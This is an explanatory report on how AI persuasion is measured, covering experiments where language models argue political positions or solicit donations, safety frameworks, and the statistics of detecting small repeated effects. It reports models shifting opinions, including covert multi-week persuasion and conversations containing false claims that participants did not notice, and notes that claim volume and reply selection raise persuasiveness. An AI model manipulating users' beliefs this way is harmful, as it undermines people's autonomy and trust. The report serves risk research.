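# Measuring AI Persuasion at Scale Through Personalization and Repeated Exposure

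## How AI persuasion is tested now

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe, prefer or do. These systems are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write and converse on almost any subject. A campaign can instruct a model to argue for a candidate, and a charity can have one ask for donations. An assistant that someone consults about taxes or schools may also influence that person's views without anyone having planned it. Political scientists and psychologists studied persuasion by humans long before these systems existed, and they now use their main tool, the randomized experiment, to study persuasion by AI.

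Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a paid volunteer has a single text conversation with a model about one issue and reports an opinion straight afterwards. Deployed assistants, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of weekly users. The same person may come back for months, and some products store what that person said before. Single-conversation experiments may therefore understate or overstate how much deployed assistants change opinions. Judging which requires knowing what these experiments measure.

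### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a typical test with adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read a statement of political opinion and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. Each participant in the treatment group chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. These chats lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again, and the researchers calculated the persuasive effect by subtracting the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's.

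Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference in ratings between the groups to the chat. If people could choose whether to chat, those who did might be more curious about politics or already half convinced, and their ratings would differ from everyone else's for those reasons too. With random assignment, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

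Ratings also drift without any persuasion, because people answer the same question a little differently the second time and some guess at what the researchers hope to see. Subtracting the control group's average removes the drift that both groups share. A good control activity resembles the treatment in everything except the persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic.

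Suppose the final averages are 61 in the treatment group and 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 9 percentage points (pp), which in this literature usually means nine points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. If the SD is 30 points, an effect of 9 points equals 0.3 SD, which can be compared with results from studies that use different scales.

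A second sample of 2,000 people would not give exactly 9. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Here it is √(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000), or about 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from about 6.4 to 11.6. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, researchers call the effect statistically significant.

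Most of the variation in final ratings comes from differences in people's first ratings, so adjusting for the first rating reduces noise and gives a narrower interval for the effect. The 2026 study does this with a regression, a formula that predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue and their group. The group's contribution to that prediction is the estimated effect.

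### What one conversation does

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in *Science*, are the broadest, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The preprint reported 76,977 participants, and press coverage repeated that number, but it was corrected to 42,357 in February 2026. The researcher Fabio Giglietto's reading notes on the *Science* version also give the lower figure. Since the models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, many participants must have had more than one.

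The leading models of the time shifted opinion by about 8 to 12 percentage points (pp). The March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok-3 by 9.1, and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o by 8.6. The two GPT-4o releases are the same size, which suggests that the difference between them came from post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a finished model responds. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with another 1.6 pp (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1). A small open model gained more than that when a second model scored at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 pp to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 GPT-4o.

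In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of chatting with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 pp (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp (52%) for GPT-4.5. Based on those percentages, the messages moved people by about 7 pp and the conversations by about 10 pp, so the messages had most of the effect that conversations did.

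A nine-minute chat delivers far more material than a 200-word message, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the back-and-forth. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI-written message with interactive exchanges designed to make people think the issue through, and the interactive ones were not clearly more persuasive. The UK result draws on many more conversations and two separate models. It is good evidence that a long AI chat persuades people more than a short AI text does, but weaker evidence about why.

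Many people have never thought hard about policy statements, so their views on them are fairly easy to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion during presidential and parliamentary election campaigns. In the American experiment, two months before the 2024 vote, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them and wrote two short answers about it, which the researchers added to the model's instructions. Each participant was then randomly assigned to a pro-Harris or pro-Trump model for three rounds of conversation. The model's replies drew on a web search whenever the system determined one was needed.

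*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, models that focused on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of this study and the *Science* paper, called the size of that effect shocking for national politics.

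Stated vote choice also moved, measured here as the share of people choosing a candidate. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for Harris ended 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group (1.8 to 4.4). The equivalent gap was 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada (5.1 to 11.8) and 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland (4.5 to 14.4).

These figures are not directly comparable with the British ones because none of the three election experiments had a neutral chat. When models push two groups in opposite directions, the gap between the groups includes both effects, so it should be larger than the effect of one model compared with no persuasion. A simple before-and-after change does not separate the model's effect from drift in opinion. Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which leaves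 the effect in real campaigns unclear. The supplement by Lin and colleagues describes a different briefing for the American study. Participants were told beforehand that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, and were told in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade. Either way, the persuasion was overt in the sense that the conversation was plainly about the disputed subject.

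The importance of effects this size depends on what else moves voters. Waldron puts the 3.9-point American shift at roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to such comparisons because the ads and the chatbots had different audiences in different settings, so they put both into one experiment. Across two studies with a total of 19,145 people, they tested seven models on two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first study, some participants watched a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate instead of chatting, and a placebo group watched something unrelated.

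The outcome was the share of people who ended up on the side the message argued for. On immigration, the human-made video ad raised this share by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average, with standard errors of 1.3 and 0.9. On the minimum wage, a technical fault meant that a blank page appeared instead of the ad, so the researchers took the ad's effect from one of their earlier experiments and reweighted it to match the new sample. This gave 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration comparison is the sound one, because the minimum wage comparison relies on the kind of borrowed estimate that the researchers criticize elsewhere.

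An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the AI's lead over ads appears to be new. But that lead is per encounter, and the median chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, while the video took at most a minute and no effort.

A 20-point shift in Chen and colleagues' study is also not twice as large as a 10-percentage-point shift in the British one, because Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale and then counted people as either supporters or not. Someone who moved one step, from neutral to mild support, counted as much as someone who moved several steps to reach support.

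Their second study, in November 2025, used newer models and always had them argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people across the line, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. Claude ranked first and Grok last on both issues, although the standard errors were between 3 and 5 points, so the estimates overlap considerably.

### AI against skilled humans

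The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who could also reply, which is a stronger test than comparing it with an advertisement. They ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had reached the semifinals or better at a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

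| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect against a neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

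The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same round of the experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its average. The debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement of 1.0 pp could have been due to chance.

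The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly their message length and pace. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, the AI's lead was 0.0 pp (with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6), its own effect dropped by 4.2 pp, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because the researchers assigned the limit at random, this result is the best available evidence that volume gives AI its edge over people, although it cannot separate the effect of the number of words from that of the speed or the number of claims.

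Researchers disagree about whether AI persuades by supplying facts. In the 2025 UK experiments, an instruction to supply as much information as possible raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues reused that instruction and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Across the kinds of human and AI persuader in the 2026 study, persuasive effect correlated very strongly with the average number of claims, and less strongly with the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

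The canvassers and the AI also talked with participants about Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is one of the few results in which people gave something up instead of moving a slider. However, donating part of a bonus the study has just provided is very different from setting up a standing order or voting.

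### Who acts on such tests

AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. In December 2023, OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks, which tracked persuasion as one category (OpenAI, 2023). Its top risk level for persuasion, "Critical", described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. The definition allowed for interactive content but did not specify how many conversations the persuasion could take, over how long, or whether the model had information about the person.

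The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a tracked category. It tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion is also missing from the second tier of research categories, which holds risks that the company studies without formal thresholds. OpenAI said that the framework covers only harms that meet a specific definition of "severe" and that persuasion does not fit it, reasoning that Mowshowitz quotes and rejects. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory matter, or handle it through its existing policies.

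The change matters in practice because tracked categories can trigger action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattack ability. Under the 2025 version, no result from a persuasion experiment could trigger such a notice, whether the experiment used one conversation or a hundred.

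In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold refers to change over the course of interactions with the model, which could include repeated exposure, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the effect of repetition. It doesn't mention personalization. In 2026, the company's researchers published a test of manipulation in which more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India interacted with a model on questions of public policy, finance or health.

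The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to the conditions of deployment. It helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of this risk includes personalized targeting and multi-turn conversations, especially where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. But a multi-turn conversation can take place in one sitting, and the code doesn't specify an effect size, a number of sessions or a number of weeks, so a developer could meet it with the standard experiment.

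### What one conversation leaves out

The most obvious gap in current tests is repeated exposure, which large samples can hide. The three attitude studies in the 2026 project drew 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, an average of nearly four each. But within each study, every session covered a different issue, so the data provide little evidence of what a fourth conversation on the same issue adds after a third. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it. The question matters more because follow-up surveys months later found that only a small part of the effect of one conversation remained. An assistant that returns to a subject every week might keep renewing a shift that would otherwise fade, or it might equally bore people or put them on their guard.

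Current experiments also lack memory of the user. When experimenters tailor a conversation, they use information the participant has just given them for that purpose. In Lin and colleagues' study of American voters, participants typed their reasons into a survey minutes before the model used them. This is profile-based personalization, which uses facts collected about a person beforehand. A deployed assistant may instead draw on months of conversation about work, health, money or family, most of it with no political purpose. Such memory-based personalization could give a model better material than any questionnaire, and perhaps more of the user's trust, but an experiment in which the model has no history with the participant cannot show whether it does.

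These experiments don't test whether people would have the conversation in the first place. Participants had signed up for paid surveys, and in the 2026 attitude studies the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and in Waldron's article Rand calls getting people to engage with a persuasive bot "a high bar to clear". Reach is the share of a population that is offered a conversation, and uptake is the share of those people who accept. The standard experiment sets both close to 100% by design. If one voter in a hundred had the conversation, and it moved that voter by 13 pp, the average across the electorate would shift by 0.13 pp, assuming that people who accept respond like the people in the experiments. An assistant that people already use every day doesn't have this problem with reach, but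 most of those people use it for something other than political argument.

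## Why small persuasive effects are hard to detect

If people's answers on a scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 30 points, an average shift of 0.13 percentage points across an electorate is about 0.004 SD. Advertisers have struggled to measure effects this small for decades. An ad costs so little per person that it can pay for itself by changing what very few people buy, and such a change is hard to distinguish from normal variation in purchases. The problem is statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

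### A profitable ad can go undetected

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 randomized experiments on digital ads for major American retailers and brokerages. The ads cost $2.8 million in total, and most of the experiments reached millions of customers. The outcome was return on investment, which is the profit from the extra sales minus the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost. A return of −100% means the ads produced no extra sales.

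The median confidence interval on a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign with an estimated return of 25% might have lost 25% of its cost or made a profit of 75%. Lewis and Rao concluded that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data, for instance two weeks of purchase records for five million people.

Small effects are hard to detect because people spend so unevenly. Most customers buy nothing from a given store in a given fortnight, and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the SD of spending was typically about ten times its mean. Lewis and Rao (2013) give carmakers as a worse case in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, an earlier version of the paper. If Americans buy a new car every five years, a firm with 15% of the market sells to 3% of them in a year, at nearly $30,000 each,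 and gets nothing from the rest. Over a single month, the SD of spending is about 20 times the mean.

In the same version's example of a typical retail campaign, the retailer spends $0.14 per person over two weeks and sales rise by 5%. Customers spend $7 on average in that time, so the ads bring in an extra $0.35 per person. With a profit margin of 50%, that is $0.175 of profit, a return of 25%. But the SD of spending is $75, so the $0.35 effect is only 0.0047 SD.

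With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is $75 × √(2/100,000), or about $0.34. The effect is barely larger than its own standard error, and the experiment would miss it 74% of the time. With a million people in each group, the standard error falls to about $0.11 and power rises to about 95%. (Both figures come from a one-sided test, which counts only an increase in sales as evidence and so needs 1.65 standard errors instead of 1.96.)

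Firms also want to know how large an ad's return was. Ten of the 25 experiments had enough power to distinguish an ad that broke even from one that had no effect, but only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment for a financial firm 1,241 times larger.

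Lewis and Rao imagine a Super Bowl ad seen by 50 million people that a broadcaster could randomize viewer by viewer. A firm would need about $2 billion in annual revenue to afford the ad. But a firm with a 50% margin and more than about $3.5 billion in revenue could not tell a 10% return from zero, because the gain would be too small next to the variation in its sales.

Bigger data sets do not help if nobody randomized who saw the ads. If an ad costs half a cent per person and each sale earns $30, the ad breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. Advertisers target likely buyers, and if the people who saw the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that gap would be 600 times the break-even effect. In 2008, the president of the data company comScore compared people who had and had not seen ads and reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao point out that if this were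 right, ads should have cost at least ten times as much as they did. Comparing heavy and light users of an AI assistant has the same weakness, because the two groups may already differ.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers can work out the necessary sample size before a study starts. If each group has n people and the effect is in SD, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/n). For 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are the threshold for significance. The other 0.84 are a margin for bad luck, because 80% of estimates land no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. If people's earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in their final answers, adjusting for them shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(1 − R²). Solving for n gives

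n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (1 − R²) / d²

where d is the effect in SD. The table applies the formula to three effects, with and without earlier answers that predict 70% of the variation.

| Effect (SD) | Same effect on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 30 (pp) | People per group, no earlier answers | People per group, R² = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 10.8 | about 120 | about 36 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | about 1,570 | about 470 |
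| 0.034 | 1.0 | about 13,600 | about 4,070 |

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the largest and smallest of these effects, 0.36 SD for one overt conversation and 0.034 SD for eight weeks of covert persuasion. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting the smaller one requires more than a hundred times as many people. A study with 120 people per group, enough to detect the effect of the overt conversation, would have about a 6% chance of a significant result for the covert persuasion, barely above the 5% chance if the persuasion did nothing. Comparisons of tailored with generic messages also require large samples, because the difference between two persuasive effects is usually smaller than either effect.

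By this formula, the retail ad would need about 720,000 people per group. Small effects are much easier to detect in attitude surveys than in sales records. Everyone gives an answer between 0 and 100, so no one person can move the average far, whereas a few large purchases can swing a store's total. People's earlier answers also predict their later ones well. In Lewis and Rao's experiments, past sales were the best predictor of later sales but explained at most 40% of the variance.

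The advantage shrinks when the outcome is a choice between two options. If half of a population supports a candidate, the SD of that yes-or-no answer is 50 percentage points, so a one-point change in the candidate's share is 0.02 SD. Detecting that change takes about 39,200 people per group without data on their earlier answers. Effects on real votes can be even harder to detect. Lewis and Rao use other researchers' figures on political advertising to estimate that, if ads won no votes, it would take 400,000 people to reliably rule out a cost of $50 per extra vote.

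Survey answers are also only a substitute for measuring what people do. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley credit clicks and surveys of purchase intent with making ads more efficient, but warn that firms that rely too heavily on these measures can lose sight of sales and spend their money badly. Researchers take a similar risk when they measure attitudes instead of behavior because it requires fewer participants.

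### What low power does to the evidence

Suppose an assistant shifts opinion by 1 percentage point, and researchers test it with 1,000 people per group without measuring their opinions beforehand. The 95% confidence interval will extend about 2.6 points on either side of the estimate, and the study will have about a 12% chance of a significant result. A careless reader would conclude from a nonsignificant result that the assistant is harmless. Yet if support for a policy rose by 1 percentage point in a population of 100 million, a net one million people would have changed sides.

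Readers learn more from a null result when they look at the whole interval. About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 1.4 percentage points between the AI and canvasser groups in a new donation decision, with an interval from −2.2 to +5.0. The AI's original lead had been 14.7 pence out of £1, so the follow-up rules out that most of that lead survived, but not that a third of it did.

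Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the study with 1,000 people per group, the true effect is 1 point, but an estimate must exceed about 2.6 points to be a significant positive result, so every such estimate will be more than two and a half times the true effect. About one in 36 significant results will have the wrong sign. Lewis and Rao noted the same problem in advertising and cited the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who called the overstatement the "exaggeration factor". It shrinks quickly as power rises. At 80% power, significant estimates are too large by only about an eighth on average.

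The main effects of single AI conversations are many times larger than their standard errors, so exaggeration is a minor worry for those estimates. It's a much bigger worry for small differences, such as the extra effect of a second conversation, especially if researchers test several differences and highlight the one that reaches significance.

When journals prefer significant findings, or researchers don't publish null results, published effects can be exaggerated across a whole field. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) tried to avoid this selection in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*. They started with the 500 best-selling American consumer brands in store data, matched 288 of them to television advertising records from 2010 to 2014, and reported the estimates for all 288. For each brand, they estimated the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when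 advertising rises by 1%.

The median elasticity was 0.014, which means that a brand at the median sells about 0.14% more when it advertises 10% more. The mean was 0.023, while earlier reviews of published estimates had found averages above 0.15, at least six times as high. The study used variation in advertising that arises from the way television time is sold, rather than a randomized experiment, and adjusted for differences between stores, seasons and months. A second method, which compared stores on either side of the borders between television markets, gave almost the same results.

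Two thirds of the 288 estimates were not significantly different from zero. Shapiro and colleagues argue that low power is not the reason, because the estimates clustered even more tightly around zero when the analysis included only brands for which the study had at least a 50% chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05. This is good evidence that large effects are rare, but weaker evidence that the effects are zero. An elasticity of 0.05 is more than three times the median estimate, so the study could still miss an effect of typical size for many of these brands.

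In an earlier version of *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2019) imitated selective publication with their own data. When they kept only the brands with positive and significant estimates, about 24% of the total, the median elasticity rose more than fivefold, from 0.0136 to 0.0728. When they instead kept only the brands with more statistical power, no estimates above 0.1 remained, which suggests that the largest effects in the full set were mostly noise.

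The researchers call this pattern strongly consistent with publication bias but not proof of it, and their imitation accounts for only part of the gap with the published reviews. Randomized cable television experiments from the 1980s also support their interpretation. Those results, which were very unlikely to have been selected for significance, averaged 0.05 for established products, at most a third of the published figure. Television advertising may have become less effective since then, which would explain why the newer estimates are even lower.

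### Ways to gain power

Measuring opinions before the persuasion starts is the cheapest way to make small effects easier to detect, but the gain is limited. If earlier answers predict half of the variation in later ones, the standard error falls by 29%, the same reduction as doubling the sample. Cutting the standard error to a tenth would require them to predict 99%. An answer from three months ago also predicts someone's current opinion less well than one from ten minutes ago, so the gain shrinks in long studies. If the share of variation predicted (R²) drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.034 SD rises from about 4,070 to about 6,780 per group. Asking people about an issue beforehand may also reveal what the study is about.

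Another remedy is to drop people and periods that the message could not have affected, because they only add noise. In *When Less Is More*, Johnson, Lewis and Reiley (2017) ran an experiment with three million Yahoo users who were past customers of a national retailer. The control group saw substitute ads, which showed the researchers who would have seen the retailer's ads and when. They could then discard the half of the campaign-period sales data that the ads could not have influenced. This made their estimates 31% more precise, the same improvement they would have gotten by enlarging the sample to 5.3 million users. The retailer's ads raised sales by a statistically significant 3.6%.

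If a chatbot argues for a policy only when the subject comes up, and that happens with one user in five, its average effect across all users is a fifth as large as its effect on those who raise the subject. A study of all users therefore needs 25 times as many people as one in which everyone raises it. If researchers can identify the users who raised the subject in both the treatment and control groups and compare only those, they need to recruit only five times as many. But the treatment must not affect who is included in the comparison. If the persuasive chatbot steers people toward the subject more often than the neutral one does, the remaining users in the two groups will no longer be alike.

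Researchers can also make effects easier to detect by strengthening the exposure or choosing people who are easier to persuade. In Lewis and Rao's set, the retailer that spent the most per person ($0.39) ran one of the most precise experiments. But the result then applies to an unusually intense campaign or receptive audience. Single-conversation AI experiments involve a similar tradeoff.

Tracking people for longer can reduce statistical power if the outcome is a running total, as it is with sales. Lewis and Rao show that adding another week makes the total effect harder to detect if that week's effect is less than half the average of the weeks before it. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week must add more than 1.75% to make the total effect easier to detect. Advertisers therefore tend to stop measuring early and may miss whatever effect remains.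 An opinion survey months later avoids this problem because it measures opinion on that day, but the effect may be much smaller by then.

Pooling studies works well when they measure the same thing. Nine studies with 1,500 people per group together have nearly the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.034 SD without adjusting for participants' earlier answers. But the pooled estimate is an average. Lewis and Rao think that some firms could learn the average return on their advertising from repeated experiments costing $500,000 each, but that this would do little to show which campaigns had worked. Pooled AI studies could likewise establish that assistants shift opinion slightly on average without showing which issues or users account for the shift. Pooling published results also carries over any bias in which results were published, and this may have distorted the reviews of television advertising.

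Researchers also need to decide, before a study starts, how small an effect it should be able to detect. This determines the sample size and gives readers a standard for judging a null result. If the smallest effect that matters is 1 percentage point, a confidence interval from −0.6 to 0.8 excludes an effect that large, but an interval from −2 to 3 does not, even though neither result is statistically significant. Advertisers can calculate the smallest effect that matters from their costs and margins. The retailer that spends $0.14 per person with a 50% margin needs an extra $0.28 in sales per person to break even. Researchers studying political persuasion have no such break-even point, so they have to justify their threshold in some other way.

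## How the effects of repeated messages add up

An effect too small to matter after one exposure could matter after fifty, depending on how exposures combine. A person's dose is the number and length of the persuasive exposures they have received. Single-conversation experiments measure the effect at one dose, but to forecast the effect of months of use, we need to know how the effect changes across the full range of doses.

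### Four possible curves

The table compares four curves, using invented numbers. In each, the first exposure shifts opinion by 1 percentage point, so an experiment with one exposure could not distinguish them.

| Relation between dose and effect | Total shift after 1 exposure (pp) | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Diminishing returns | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
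| S-shaped | 1 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Rise, then fall | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

If the effect is proportional to the dose, researchers can multiply the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures, at least until people reach the end of the scale. With diminishing returns, each exposure in this example adds 70% as much as the one before, and multiplying by 20 overstates the total sixfold. An S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, steeply once the dose passes a threshold, and then levels off. In this case, multiplying understates the effect of a few exposures, and researchers who tested only one might wrongly conclude that the message is harmless. If the effect rises and then falls, multiplying overstates it, and the later exposures in a long enough campaign reverse some of the earlier effect.

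Advertising researchers call the period when repetition helps "wear-in". "Wear-out" is the point at which more repetition adds nothing or reduces the effect. In the table, the curve that eventually falls matches the diminishing-returns curve for the first ten exposures, so a study that stopped at ten would miss the decline.

### Carryover between exposures

Timing matters as well as number. If 20 messages arrive over a year instead of a day, much of each one's effect may fade before the next arrives. Marketers account for this with adstock, a running total of past exposures in which each one counts for less as time passes:

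A(t) = x(t) + kA(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the exposure in period t, and k is the fraction of the previous total that carries over. The idea goes back to a 1962 model by the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow.

Suppose a retailer shows a customer one ad a week, half of the adstock carries over each week (k = 0.5), and each unit of adstock raises the customer's spending by 2%. Adstock is 1 in the first week, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so spending is up by 2%, 3%, 3.5% and 3.75%. If the retailer stops after the fourth week, the increase halves every week, to about 1.9% in the fifth week and 0.9% in the sixth. If the ads continue, the increase approaches a limit of 4%.

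After t weeks with one ad each, adstock is 1 + k + k² + … + k^(t−1), which equals (1 − k^t)/(1 − k). As the weeks pass, k^t shrinks toward zero and adstock approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − k), where the amount that fades each week equals the amount the new ad adds. Under steady exposure, the long-run effect is therefore 1/(1 − k) times the effect of a single ad.

The ceiling depends heavily on k. With k = 0.2 it is 1.25 times a single dose, and with k = 0.9 it is 10 times, although adstock then takes 22 weeks to reach 90% of the ceiling. An experiment that measures spending straight after one ad can estimate the 2% effect but not k, so its result is compatible with a long-run effect of 2.5% or of 20%. The ceiling also depends on the interval between exposures. If half of the adstock carries over each week but the ads come every four weeks, only about 6% remains by the next ad, and the ceiling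 is 1.07 times a single dose.

Adstock alone gives every exposure the same value, no matter how many came before. To let that value vary, modelers often pass adstock through the Hill function, A^s/(A^s + h^s), where A is the adstock and h is the adstock that produces half of the maximum effect. The curve is S-shaped if s is above 1 and has diminishing returns from the start if s is 1 or less.

### The three-exposure rule

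Many advertisers used to believe that consumers had to reach a threshold of several exposures before an ad could work. Herbert Krugman proposed a version of this idea in the 1970s, in what became known as the three-hit theory. In 1979, the Association of National Advertisers published *Effective Frequency*, Michael Naples's book on how often to advertise. Erwin Ephron objected in the 1990s that ads mostly remind people who are already about to buy, so one exposure at the right moment is enough.

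Two members of Google's marketing research team, Pablo Perez and Jesús Martín Calvo, sided with Ephron in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google researchers question advertising frequency orthodoxy in new analysis*, they used data from thousands of YouTube ad experiments, in which two exposures had 1.5 to 1.8 times the effect of one. The second exposure therefore added at least half as much as the first, which is evidence against a threshold at three. But the experiments compared people who were shown an ad with a control group, which does not by itself randomize how many times each person saw the ad.

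Perez and Martín Calvo attribute S-shaped curves to poor measurement. Statistical models of a company's total advertising cannot detect the small effect of light exposure, so ads seem to start working only when spending is high. Opinion surveys can mislead in the same way. Suppose every exposure shifts opinion by 1 percentage point, and researchers test one, two and four exposures with 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 30 points. Their chances of finding a significant effect are about 12%, 32% and 85%. Most likely, only the four-exposure group will show a significant effect, which a reader could easily mistake for a threshold.

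The meta-analysis *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined the results of many studies. In experiments, people's attitudes were most favorable after about ten exposures. Their recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, New Neuromarketing's summary of the meta-analysis for marketers, reports that repetition improves attitudes more when exposures are spread out and people are not very involved.

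### Why the dose itself must be random

Companies keep large records of how many ads each person saw and what that person did next. These records are misleading because people who are more active online see more ads and also do more of everything else. Lewis and colleagues call this activity bias. In one of their examples, a national brand advertised on Yahoo's front page for a day, and searches related to the brand roughly doubled among people who saw the ad. But searches also jumped in a randomly chosen control group that saw an unrelated ad, because everyone in both groups was online that day. The brand's ad itself increased searches by 5.1%.

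The bias can also hide a benefit. In an experiment with ads on Yahoo and 1.6 million customers of a retailer, researchers set aside the control group and compared customers who had seen the ads with those who had not. The ads appeared to reduce sales, and the apparent drop was three times as large as the increase suggested by the full experiment. The people who used Yahoo most saw the most ads, but they bought less from this retailer whether or not it advertised to them.

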